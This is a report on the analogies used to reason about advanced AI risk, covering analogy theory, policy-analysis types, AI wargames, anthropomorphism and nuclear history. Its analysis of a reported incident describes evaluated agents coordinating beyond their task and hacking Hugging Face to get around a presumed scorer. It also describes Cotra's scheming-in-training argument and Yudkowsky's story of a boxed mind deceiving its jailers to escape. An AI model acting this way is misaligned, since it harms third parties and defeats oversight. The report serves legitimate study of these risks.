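# Analogies Used to Describe the Risks of Advanced AI

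## The four types of analogy and how they structure a problem

An analogy applies a conclusion from a known case to a less known one because the two cases share relations. People who argue about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with nuclear weapons, electricity, evolution, thermostats, genies and unruly employees, partly because much of what worries them has not happened yet and has left no record to study. Policy analysis, the study of how governments define and tackle public problems, divides such comparisons into four types: personal, direct, symbolic and fantasy.

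Before anyone has made an argument, the choice of analogy can lead people looking at the same AI system to see different problems, consult different experts and propose different remedies. Some regulators treat an AI system as a product, like a kettle or a car seat. The problem is then a defective item sold to a buyer, the relevant experts are test engineers and liability lawyers, and the remedy is testing before sale, with a recall if the tests missed something. Someone who compares AI with nuclear weapons worries instead about who possesses it, consults arms control specialists, and may well propose an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

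In *AI is Like…*, a review of AI metaphors from the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas writes that framing AI as a product misses risks that arise while a developer is still building a system. The frame is also poorly suited to harms to fundamental rights that are hard to classify as harm to consumers. More generally, Maas argues, the terms people choose affect which academic disciplines study a technology, which of its effects reach regulators' agenda, and which policy tools come to mind.

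Four terms for the dangers come up throughout the debate. *Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, for example by attacking a computer network. *Misalignment* is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down a system. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The dangers can combine. A misaligned system that its operators can still switch off may cause only an accident, while a misaligned superintelligence might be able to stop them from switching it off. An analogy that fits one of these dangers may be useless for another. For example, a story about a genie that grants wishes too literally illustrates misalignment but does little to explain the risk of misuse by terrorists.

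### Source, target and disanalogy

An analogy compares a known case, the *source*, to another case, the *target*, which here is advanced AI. *Are Scientific Analogies Metaphors?* (Gentner, 1981) precisely describes what carries over from the source to the target. Gentner calls her account structure mapping and uses the term "base" for the source.

Her main example is Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the hydrogen atom with the solar system, in which the nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electron to a planet. The analogy carries over the relations between the objects. In both systems, the central body is more massive than the outer one and attracts it, and the outer body revolves around the central one. The analogy does not carry over the attributes of individual objects, so it does not imply that the nucleus is hot or yellow, or that it weighs 10³⁰ kilograms. In Gentner's notation, a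 mapping pairs each object *b* in the source with an object *t* in the target. For a relation *F*, the analogy asserts that if *F*(*b*₁, *b*₂) is true, so is *F*(*t*₁, *t*₂). For an attribute *A*, the truth of *A*(*b*₁) implies nothing about *A*(*t*₁). When both attributes and relations match, as between a helium atom and a neon atom, the comparison is a literal similarity rather than an analogy.

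The relations are most useful when they constrain one another, a quality Gentner calls systematicity. Gravity between sun and planet follows the equation *F* = *Gmm*′/*r*², where *m* and *m*′ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Replacing the masses with the charges *q* and *q*′, and *G* with −1, gives the equation for the electric force in the atom, *F* = −*qq*′/*r*². If the force between two given masses weakens, the distance between them must have grown, and the same inference holds for two given charges. A physicist can therefore use the solar system to predict something about the atom, which a loose collection of resemblances would not allow.

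Gentner points out that even good analogies lead to false predictions. The solar system model of the atom works reasonably well for hydrogen and less well for heavier atoms. A critic must therefore do more than find a difference between source and target, since there always is one. Here, a *disanalogy* means a difference that breaks the step on which the conclusion depends. An AI model has no weight or packaging, but that doesn't weaken the comparison with products. The comparison is used to conclude that inspection before sale prevents injury, which assumes that the sale comes before the injury. That assumption fails if a system can do damage during training or internal testing, before anyone has bought it.

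Galileo's dialogue on the motion of the earth, which Gentner analyses at length, shows how much an argument can depend on a relation of this kind. Simplicius, the defender of Aristotle, believes that the earth stands still because a stone dropped from a tower lands at its foot. He thinks the stone would fall behind if the earth moved. He accepts a comparison with a stone dropped from the mast of a ship, since he assumes that on a moving ship the stone lands behind the mast. Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, raises several differences between ships and the earth, and Simplicius agrees that none of them matters. Salviati then points out that the stone lands at the foot of the mast whether or not the ship moves. Because Simplicius has already approved the mapping, he must accept that the stone at the tower does not show whether the earth moves. He accepted a sound analogy but was wrong about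 its source, the ship, and debaters who draw analogies from half-remembered history risk the same mistake.

Gentner also distinguishes an analogy's *clarity* from its *richness*. An analogy is clear when each object in the source corresponds to exactly one object in the target, and rich when it carries over many predicates for each object. An analogy without clarity can be impossible to refute, because its defender can answer every objection by switching to a different set of correspondences. Gentner had 20 people rate 20 scientific and 20 literary comparisons. The experimenters had chosen half of each kind as good examples and half as poor ones. The good scientific comparisons scored higher on clarity and lower on richness than the poor ones, while the good literary comparisons were richer than the poor ones and about equally clear. The sample is small, but the result suggests a reason to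 be suspicious of comparing AI to a demon or an alien, because such images are rich and it is hard to say which relation between a demon and its summoner is supposed to hold for a computer program.

### From a method for inventors to a method for policy analysts

The four types come from *Synectics* (1961), a book by William Gordon, who had worked on techniques of invention at the American consulting firm Arthur D. Little. The name, from the Greek, refers to the joining of unrelated elements. Synecticsworld's *The Original Synectics Book available as an Ebook*, a notice from the firm that promotes the method, summarises the underlying theory that emotion matters more than intellect in creative work. Gordon used comparisons to produce new ideas, and cared about their accuracy only so far as it helped him do that.

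*Synectics* (Wilson, Greer and Johnson, 1973), an article for teachers of gifted children, describes how a synectics session runs. A leader presents a problem and an expert explains it. The participants suggest the obvious solutions, and the expert or the leader shows why most of them will not work. The participants restate the problem in their own words, choose one version, and deliberately stop thinking about it. The leader then asks questions that call for analogies. Finally, the group tries to "force-fit" whatever has come up to the original problem, and starts again if nothing fits.

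The leader can ask for any of four kinds of analogy. In a personal analogy, participants imagine how it would feel to be, for example, a polluted river. In a direct analogy, they look for a similar problem that has already been solved, usually in nature. Engineers planning a tunnel might study how insects dig. A symbolic analogy reduces the problem to two or three words, like a book title, that express its contradiction. Wilson and colleagues give the example "Burning Ice" for a process that involves both heating and freezing. In a fantasy analogy, the group suspends the laws of nature. A group that needs to get water up a mountain might start by supposing that water flows uphill.

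William Dunn, of the University of Pittsburgh, adopted the four types in his textbook *Public Policy Analysis*. He presents them as a method of *problem structuring*, which means deciding what the problem is before trying to solve it (sixth edition, chapter *Structuring Policy Problems*, pages 99 and 100). Dunn writes that people often fail to see that a problem which looks new is actually an old one, and so they overlook solutions they already have.

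In Dunn's version, analysts who construct a *personal* analogy try to experience a situation from the position of someone else, such as a policymaker or a client. The purpose is political, and Dunn quotes Raymond Bauer, a scholar of policy formation, who thought that analysts who could not "think 'politically'", at least in role play, would never understand how policy comes about.

In a *direct* analogy, analysts look for similar relationships among two or more problem situations. Dunn's example is drug addiction, which analysts have modeled on contagious disease. In this model, a user who introduces friends to heroin corresponds to an infected person, and it becomes natural to ask how to interrupt transmission.

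A *symbolic* analogy takes an abstract process as its source. Dunn mentions servomechanisms, devices that correct their own behaviour, such as thermostats and automatic pilots. Like a policy under regular review, they adapt through feedback, in which information about a system's output returns to whatever controls it.

The *fantasy* type leaves analysts "completely free", in Dunn's words, to explore similarities with an imaginary state of affairs. His example is defence against nuclear attack, for which he cites Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), with Philip Green's *Deadly Logic* (1966) as a critique.

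### What Dunn changed

Dunn kept Gordon's labels and changed what stands under them, most of all for the personal and symbolic types.

For Gordon, a personal analogy means identifying with a thing. In an exercise from a University of Udine handbook, children imagine that they are a sleeping cow that has to leave an adventure playground and would like to move somewhere quieter without waking up. A teaching text on Boise State Pressbooks, following Gordon, suggests imagining oneself as a potted plant in the corner. Dunn's analysts instead take the place of another person, with an office, interests and something to lose, to learn about the politics of a problem. Both senses are useful for thinking about AI, since one can imagine being the minister who must decide about a machine or being the machine itself. *Personal analogy* therefore covers both from here on.

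The gap is wider for the symbolic type. The Boise State text gives Gordon's later name for phrases like "Burning Ice" as "compressed conflict", an apt one, since they combine two incompatible ideas. Such phrases have no parts to compare and are closer to poetry, which is roughly what Gordon wanted. A thermostat, however, has a sensor, a set temperature and a heater, and an analyst can pair each of these with something in a government department and then check whether the relations hold. Dunn's symbolic analogies can therefore be clear and systematic by Gentner's standards.

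Dunn changed the other two types, direct and fantasy analogy, less. Gordon's groups looked for direct analogies mainly in nature, while Dunn looks for them in other policy problems. Dunn defines fantasy analogy as permissively as Gordon does, but uses a different kind of example. Gordon's water flowing uphill is physically impossible, whereas Dunn's nuclear attack is possible but has not occurred. The fantasy type therefore covers two quite different kinds of source, impossible things such as genies and possible events that have not happened.

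### The wrong problem, solved

Dunn's interest in this comes from a concern with *Type III errors*, in which people solve the wrong problem because somebody formulated it wrongly. The name builds on two terms from statistics, where a Type I error is finding an effect that is not there and a Type II error is missing one that is. *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis* illustrates the Type III error with a story adapted from the systems theorist Russell Ackoff.

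The tenants of an office building complain about long waits for the elevators, and some threaten to leave. The manager calls in engineers, who suggest adding elevators, installing faster ones, or using a computer to route the existing ones, but each option costs more than the rents can justify. During a break in a staff brainstorming session, a young assistant from human resources suggests putting full-length mirrors in the elevator lobbies. The mirrors work because the tenants were complaining out of boredom, and the wait seems short when they can inspect themselves and discreetly watch each other. The engineers' proposals were competent, but they addressed transport rather than boredom.

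The story is a weak illustration of analogy because no one in it uses one; the mirrors came out of brainstorming. It is also a fable with a built-in answer, whereas people working on AI cannot test a solution so easily. Dunn gives a less tidy example from American jails. Reformers assumed that jails were overcrowded because too many people were held awaiting trial, and they favoured releasing more defendants before trial. But defendants who are already at home have less reason to plead guilty in exchange for a lighter charge. Fewer guilty pleas lead to more trials and longer delays, so those still in custody wait longer. The jail population could end up larger than before. An analogy can help an analyst notice this kind of mistake, but it can also cause one if a source from the wrong field supplies both a ready-made problem and its remedy.

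To guard against bad sources, Dunn's textbook uses the plausibility of the comparison, which he defines as the degree to which the problem situation resembles the others taken as analogies. This criterion is weak because everything resembles everything else in some respect, and it does not specify which respects count. Gentner's distinction partly fixes this by focusing on the relations that the conclusion uses rather than on surface likeness. Stricter tests exist, and they become important when someone offers an analogy as evidence about AI and not merely as a source of ideas.

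Dunn writes in his paper on problem structuring that the creative use of metaphors and analogies is "in fact untested", largely because nobody has specified what would count as a solution. Such methods are also hard to replicate. One analyst may describe traffic as a river and another as an electric current, and no procedure exists that would lead them to the same analogy. Dunn contrasts this with his study of the American speed limit, for which he collected the rival explanations that 38 state officials had given for changes in road deaths. He counted 718 explanations, 109 of them distinct, and found almost nothing new after the twenty-second official, a count that another researcher could repeat. Several of the explanations, such as unemployment and the price of oil, accounted for the rise and fall in deaths better than the speed limit did.

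Synectics has been put through something like a trial, though not a very informative one for this purpose. Saward (1976), in a thesis on the method, found little independent evidence that it works and judged one British study the most systematic. In that study, a researcher named Parker ran 71 sessions over two years at Ferodo, a maker of brake linings, and 69 per cent of them reached a solution. He also gave the same problems and the same amount of time to a trained group and an untrained one, matched by discipline, status, age and sex. On a scientific problem the two groups had virtually identical ideas, but only the trained group developed them into a satisfactory solution. A managerial problem gave a similar result, and the untrained group became bad-tempered and lost its way. In a third session the trained group produced 48 ideas and the untrained group 10.

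These are a handful of sessions in one company. A larger problem is that synectics training covers much besides analogy. Participants learn to listen, to paraphrase one another and to name an idea's merits before attacking it. According to Saward, the excursion into imagery is a supplementary step for when a group gets stuck. If two groups have the same ideas and only one develops them, these discussion skills seem a better explanation than metaphor. Finding a solution that pleases a client at a brake factory is also very different from forming a true belief about AI.

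### Sorting the comparisons people make about AI

Maas's review sorts 55 comparisons for AI into five themes. *Essence* covers what AI is, such as a brain, an alien, a black box or a trick. *Operation* covers how it works, for instance as an optimisation process or as autocomplete on a grand scale. *Relation* covers how people relate to it, for instance as a tool, an animal, a slave or a child of the mind. *Function* covers its uses, and *impact* covers its unintended effects, including pollution and global catastrophe.

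Maas's themes sort comparisons by the aspect of AI they describe, while Dunn's types sort them by the kind of source, and the results differ a good deal. Maas's LawAI review puts both nuclear weapons and electricity under function, and Dunn would class both as direct analogies. But evolution appears under two of Maas's themes, operation (AI works as an evolutionary process) and relation (AI is humanity's evolutionary successor). Maas also uses "analogy" and "metaphor" more or less interchangeably and includes plain descriptions, such as "software" and "field of science", which don't carry over a conclusion from another subject.

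His list better shows which descriptions compete in a given debate. Dunn's types are more useful for judging whether a comparison holds, because the kind of source determines what a critic can check. A direct analogy draws on a historical or scientific record, so a critic can look up whether the record is as described. For a symbolic analogy, a critic can check whether the abstract process really occurs in the target. A fantasy analogy has no record to check, and a personal analogy depends on how well a person can imagine being someone or something else. Maas holds that in some sense an analogy cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems right for a slogan but too generous to an analogy used to make a prediction, as in Simplicius's case.

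None of Dunn's four examples concerns AI. This report extends his scheme to AI comparisons, and neither he nor Maas made the assignments that follow. Comparisons with nuclear weapons, evolution, electricity, aviation and genetic engineering count as direct analogies. Comparisons with a thermostat or another feedback system count as symbolic, and those with genies, imagined machines and invented futures count as fantasy. A comparison is personal when someone imagines being the machine or one of the people who must deal with it.

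The same source can produce two types of analogy, depending on what a speaker takes from it. Comparing AI to an unruly employee is a direct analogy if the speaker is thinking of disobedience in real firms, and a personal one if they ask what they would do under a boss they had outgrown. Comparisons with nuclear weapons are direct when they refer to the programmes that built the weapons or the treaties that limit them. But two nuclear powers have never exchanged nuclear strikes, so a speaker who reasons from such an exchange is using a fantasy analogy in Dunn's sense, and an objection based on the history of arms control may not apply to it.

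## Personal analogies: taking the place of the machine or the policymaker

In one kind of personal analogy, people imagine being the AI, or someone who depends on it, mostly to argue about how dangerous advanced AI would be. In the other, they play an official or executive, more often for training or to find out which decisions a crisis would force on people.

### Being the AI, or depending on it

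*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a short story that casts humanity as the AI. The average person has an IQ of 140, and one day the stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second, in a pattern that carries data. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, having conveyed some four million bits, and scientists have ten years to study the pattern before the next one arrives. Over the following decades they work out much of the physics of a universe unlike their own. They later conclude that its inhabitants are running our universe as a computer simulation and are not very bright. Humanity pretends to be stupid, persuades the senders to give it access to their internet, and gains the means to act in their world before the senders suspect anything. All of this takes half a billion years of human time, which is three days for the senders.

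Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using evidence efficiently, and that a superintelligence with a webcam might already be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. The second half of the story adds an advantage in speed, since by the story's figures the humans live about 60 billion times as fast as the senders. A reader who had pictured an AI safely shut in a box now takes the AI's place, with plenty of time to plan.

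Yudkowsky assumes this speed without arguing for it. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias objected that a few facts about physics are compatible with many kinds of mind, so the prisoners could not learn from them how to manipulate their jailers. That seems a fair criticism of the story, but it matters less for current AI models, which can learn about human psychology from an enormous amount of human writing instead of inferring it from physics.

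The larger gap is that nothing in the plot shows an AI would want to get out. The humans in the story want to because they are human. Early on, some careful thinkers warn that whoever is moving the stars may not share our motives, but few readers will think to apply that warning to the humans, even though they represent the machine. The story therefore supports claims about a superintelligence's abilities better than claims about its goals.

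In a 2021 guest post on the blog Cold Takes, AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra asks the reader to imagine being an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child has no trusted adviser, sees no résumés and cannot check references, so the child must choose using a work trial or interview of their own design. The applicants differ in motive. Saints want to help, Sycophants will do whatever pleases the child in the short term, and Schemers want the company for their own purposes.

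Cotra considers tests a child might think of. The child could ask applicants to explain their strategies, but cannot tell a good strategy from one that only sounds good. If the child picks the adult whose decisions are most like their own, the company will be run on an eight-year-old's judgement. A long trial period doesn't help much either, since a Schemer can behave well until the job is secure.

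She also explains that the child represents a human developer and the hiring process represents training, which searches through possible models for one that performs well. The child judges applicants only by how they behave, as developers mostly do with models whose inner workings they cannot read. The analogy is clear in Gentner's sense, and a critic can check each part separately.

The applicants are the weakest part of the analogy. Some are bound to be Schemers because adults come to an interview with motives they formed elsewhere, whereas a model's motives, if it has any, come from the training itself. Cotra therefore gives a separate argument for how a model could become a Schemer. Suppose developers train a model to design medicines, and early in training a drive to understand chemistry happens to score well. Training may strengthen that drive instead of a wish to help patients. If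 the model later works out that it is in training, it could act helpfully to stop its developers from changing the drive. Each step is possible, but the argument depends on how training works, and the story of the child does little to support it. Cotra calls the analogy imperfect and reports that optimists find it too anthropomorphic because they doubt that models will have long-term goals.

The child's ignorance also matches that of developers less closely than it once did. The eight-year-old gets one interview and cannot see anyone's notes. Developers can run the same model thousands of times and read the reasoning it writes down as it works, although it is unclear how far they can trust that reasoning.

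Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, also puts humans in the place of a child, but finds some hope in the comparison. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts", as Rogelberg reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025). Hinton thinks that trying to keep smarter machines permanently subservient will not work, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. He knows of only one case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother. The technology columnist Palmer quotes him as expecting the arrangement to last because most such AI mothers would not want us to die, and so would not want to lose the instinct.

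A single real case, such as Hinton's example of a mother and her baby, is enough to show that greater intelligence does not have to lead to domination. The example is much less useful as a plan for building AI, because babies did not install their mothers' instincts and the comparison does not show how to install one in a machine. "Control" also overstates the influence babies have. A mother responds to crying, but she decides when the baby sleeps and what it eats. The baby will also grow up, whereas people would remain less capable than the machine. Hinton may accept all this. The commentary site illuminem quotes him telling CNN that "if it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me".

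In Cotra's terms, Hinton's mother is a Saint, so his comparison begins after the eight-year-old has hired well. It describes a good outcome but does not help anyone tell a mother from a babysitter who plans to steal.

### Playing the official

In the second use, participants keep their human motives but take on someone else's job. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise in which teams act as governments and AI companies. They choose which research to fund and which policies to pursue, partly in secret, and facilitators work out the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox et al., 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. It reports that races between the teams were destabilising and that international agreements often emerged but were hard to keep. Cybersecurity was important throughout,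 and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, has its own tabletop game, in which players take parts such as the American president, the head of a leading AI company or the AI systems themselves. The scenario draws on about 25 of these exercises, held while it was being developed.

Such games are good at exposing gaps in a plan. A single game can reveal that nobody at the table, including the player representing the White House, knows who could order a company to stop a training run. The games are weaker evidence of how likely an outcome is. If most of them end in a race, the cause may be the incentives of real governments, but it may equally be the rules, the facilitators' rulings or the sort of person who volunteers for an AI war game. Forty-three games under one family of rules are also far from 43 independent observations. The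 AI 2027 exercises involve circularity as well, since people with a particular view of the future designed the game that then informed their account of it.

A comparison group would help. Organisers could change one rule in half of the games, for instance by letting inspectors verify agreements, and see whether agreements last longer in those games. To test whether playing improves judgement, they could randomly assign officials to the game or a written briefing, then give both groups the same problem. The first experiment would still only show how players respond to a rule when they know the stakes are not real.

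A game in which someone plays the AI combines both kinds of personal analogy, and it needs particular caution. The player has to decide what goals the AI has, and will probably draw on human motives or on films. If the AI then betrays its developers, the other players learn how they respond to a betrayal, but not how likely one is.

### Whether human motives belong in the machine

*Anthropomorphism* here means reading human motives into a system that may lack them. The case for limited anthropomorphism begins with how developers build language models. A model first learns to predict human writing, which is full of people who want things, fear things and make excuses. Developers then train it to play a human-like part, usually a helpful assistant. If a model produces what such a character would plausibly say next, knowing the character helps predict what the model will say.

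*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops this into an account of chatbots as role-players. In one example, a chatbot claims to have thought of an object and the user asks questions to guess it. If the user gives up and asks for the answer several times from the same point in the conversation, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier replies. A person would have had one object in mind throughout, but the chatbot was only playing the part of someone who did. This account allows people to use words like "believes" about the character without assuming that the system itself believes anything. Shanahan and his colleagues recognise that this is not especially reassuring, because a system that plays a character determined to survive could do real damage if it can send emails or move money.

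The account is from 2023, and developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A character learned from novels may explain less about a system that has spent months being scored on tasks. (Breunig (2026), in *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, makes a related complaint about news coverage, which he thinks plays up the agency of models and leaves out the people who train them.)

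Critics would rather change the vocabulary. Mint's opinion column *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* argues that people judge AI by what its behaviour resembles because that is easier than finding out how it works. "Hallucinating" suggests a mind that has lost touch with reality, but the system has only generated likely words that happen to be false. "Learning" means fitting parameters, and an "agent" is a program that calls software tools in a loop. Researchers have also tried to make the systems themselves sound less human. In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett, DeVrio and colleagues (2025) asked people to edit AI-generated text to make it seem less human-like, then combined these edits with earlier proposals in an inventory of possible changes.

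Plainer words can stop a user from trusting a chatbot as a friend, but they are less useful for prediction. "Calls tools in a loop" describes both an agent that books a flight and one that breaks into a company. Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means* offers a more workable distinction between weak anthropomorphism, which uses human terms to predict what a system will do, and strong anthropomorphism, which treats the system as human in every respect. On this view, "the AI wants a high score" is acceptable if it leads to correct predictions, and a critic has to show that it leads to wrong ones.

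### What the Hugging Face agents were after

A July 2026 incident allows a rough test. OpenAI was evaluating its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and intended each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Much of the press described a revolt. Newport's *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?* notes that The Hill wrote that the agents "went rogue" and that the Associated Press recalled the director of *The Terminator*. *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, by the newsletter writer ndurner, notes that TIME asked how OpenAI had "lost control". Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* says that "rogue" suggests an agent rebelled or became malicious. In that article, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, rejected the word because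 the system had done what OpenAI asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, would keep it for behaviour far outside what the developer intended, and said that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task.

One would expect rebels to seek freedom, avoid being switched off, or hurt whoever had confined them, but the best public evidence suggests the agents had other motives. That evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The report draws on about 1,300 records of agents' actions, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

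Most of the agents seem to have been trying to get a passing grade. Many had an exercise that a flaw in the benchmark made impossible. They soon found a way to produce the correct answers anyway, but their reasoning assumed that an automated scorer would fail any agent that had obtained its answer improperly. They treated Hugging Face as a possible source of information about this scorer. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 cited access to the scorer or information about it as a reason, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and the solutions or records for roughly 30 per cent. The check they were trying to get around did not exist, as far as Wijk and colleagues could establish.

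This differs from the cheating many people had assumed. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* explained that the agents had concluded Hugging Face would have the solution to their test. Cotra, who had invented the eight-year-old analogy five years earlier and was now one of the investigators, had also expected stolen answer keys. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she lists this among five things she was very wrong about. So a rebel was a poor model for these agents, and a student who steals the exam answers was only somewhat better. A student who already has the answers and worries about having to show the working is much closer, but only someone who knew about the supposed scorer would think of that student.

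The figures should be read with some caution because the three investigators had only six days and far more text than they could read. AI agents did most of the sorting, and the investigators had no time to check the classification of motives in detail. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. According to the report, this model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Also, a model's written reasoning, like a person's diary, is evidence of motives but not proof of them.

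In Live Science's *No, OpenAI’s model didn’t go rogue when it hacked into HuggingFace*, the cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley attributed the failure to people who set an objective, relaxed the controls and underestimated the model. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, accepts nearly all of this but finds the "didn't go rogue" framing deeply misleading, because a system that pursues its assigned goal by any available means can be as harmful as one with a goal of its own. He seems right. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some that it was unethical, but these reservations rarely stopped them, and none tried to alert a human.

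Human terms better describe how the agents treated one another. Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models* uses three of them to explain the agents' behavior, and the records contain something like all three. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. Other agents ran experiments that would help only their peers and could ruin their own chance of passing, sometimes after a peer had pressed them to keep a promise.

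The Mint column says that the agents were not loyal to any collective and were merely optimising for the goal they had been set. That fits badly with the agents that gave up their own attempts for the sake of others. However, many of those agents believed that they had already disqualified themselves, and one wrote that its own utility was "maybe already near zero", so giving up was not much of a sacrifice. Only 21 of the 100 agents in the sample cited helping their peers or returning a favour as a reason for joining the attack.

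### When a human motive predicts better than the training

A rival explanation for nearly all the agents' seemingly human behavior, including their persistence and their help for peers, is that developers trained them to behave that way. Breunig quotes an OpenAI job advertisement for the team that trains its agents, which describes the agents as persistent, proactive and able to collaborate with people and other agents. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that developers had trained the agents to work with other agents in certain cases. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* adds that OpenAI wiped the agents' communication channels between training and testing, and that the agents rebuilt them because training had reinforced the habit.

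The training account is most useful when a person would have stopped. Most people would give up on an impossible exercise, or at least wouldn't commit a crime to complete it. Cheung identifies the resulting mistake of assuming that because no human would go to such lengths for a silly test, an AI won't either. Anyone who knew that training had rewarded persistence and high scores, and had seldom rewarded giving up, had better reason to expect trouble.

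But "developers reward it for passing" is also a description of training, and on its own it suggests an agent that looks after its own score and ignores everyone else's, so it would not have led anyone to expect volunteers. Predicting them required either the detail about collaboration, which outsiders did not have, or the ordinary knowledge that people in a group under pressure tend to help each other and go along with the rest. A human motive is probably the better guide when people have often written about the situation and nobody outside the company knows what training rewarded. The more specific and heavier the rewards were, the more reason there is to prefer a description of them.

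Almost all of these explanations came after the event, when either kind can be made to fit. The METR investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so its findings don't show which kind is right. Developers could test this by training two copies of a model that has learned from human writing, one with rewards for collaboration and one without, and putting both among agents that ask for help at some disadvantage to the helper. Forecasters would write down their predictions beforehand, some knowing only the story and others only how the copies were trained. If both copies help, the motive probably came from the human writing, and imagining oneself in the machine's place is a reasonable way to anticipate it. If only the rewarded copy helps, the training record is the better guide.

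## Direct analogies with the history of nuclear weapons

Finding out whether an AI system shares a human motive takes new experiments. The comparison with nuclear weapons, a direct analogy in Dunn's sense, is based on a much fuller record, because historians have spent eighty years studying the budgets, committee minutes and spy reports.

### The case for the comparison

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons are usually comparing the situations the two technologies create, not how they work. In both cases, the same knowledge serves peaceful and destructive ends. A reactor can produce both electricity and plutonium, and a model that helps to design medicines may also help to design a pathogen, as Makrehchi points out in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025). The worst outcomes of both technologies are catastrophic, possibly for everyone. Great powers also fear what a rival would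 do with a lead, so each has a reason to keep developing the technology even if all would prefer that everyone stopped.

AI researchers who warn about systems that do not exist yet are in a similar position to the physicists who saw the danger of nuclear weapons early. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, twelve years before anyone built a bomb, and realised that it could have military uses. In 1944, Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt of a postwar arms race.

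The nuclear case also offers unusually good evidence. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calls the bomb's development something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers in the Second World War attempted to build one and ran into different obstacles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use nuclear arms control as their main reference point partly because it is the most extensive record of hostile superpowers building agreements that each side could verify. Few other cases help show whether the United States and China could limit a technology that each fears in the other's hands.

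Ord himself doesn't treat the history as a map. He calls it "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land".

### What 43 works have taken from it

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that are mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and reports that combined AI with nuclear terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation". She scanned titles, abstracts and introductions, then checked the reference lists of the works she selected. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed applying existing international law to particular AI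 applications.

Hatz sorts these papers by the problem they address. Some study the early years of a transformative technology, mainly the period between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first attempts at international control. Their lessons are mostly warnings that secrets leak and that a plan fails if it looks like one country's bid for dominance. Others deal with international security and borrow ideas about races, deterrence and the control of scarce materials. A third group proposes international institutions and agreements. The model these papers cite and criticise most often is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, and most of them express doubt that it could be copied directly.

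The remaining works discuss safety regulation within a country and draw on nuclear power more than on weapons. They propose requiring developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold, as modern nuclear safety rules do, and to report accidents and near misses to a regulator. Some discuss nuclear liability law, which often holds plant operators responsible for accidents and requires insurance. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic, perhaps because a regulator of nuclear plants doesn't need a rival power's agreement.

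Her main conclusion is that the analogy is useful even where the two cases differ. It provides a vocabulary for strategic competition and warnings about what fails. It also justifies discussing bold proposals, since governments once seriously considered giving an international body control of atomic energy. She argues that critics who list differences between AI and nuclear weapons overlook these uses.

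She is right about the vocabulary. A term such as "second strike" helps people describe a situation precisely, including how it differs from the Cold War. She is also right about the licence, because one precedent is enough to show that governments can consider a radical plan. But a warning needs matching relations just as much as a recommendation does, since a plan that failed in 1946 is a warning about AI only if whatever made it fail is also present for AI. Hatz's selection also limits what the review can show. By design, it covers people who already found something to learn from nuclear history, so it is not very surprising that they find it useful.

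### Szilard's secrecy campaign

Szilard kept his idea of a chain reaction secret by transferring his patent application to the British Navy. According to Ord, only one other physicist, Lev Landau in the Soviet Union, had the same idea over the next five years. In December 1938, Otto Hahn discovered fission in Germany and published almost immediately. Within about a week of hearing the news, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each realized that a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard wanted to ask Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep silent, but a bad cold delayed him. Fermi eventually agreed, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published in *Nature* in March and April 1939. A week after the second article, German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

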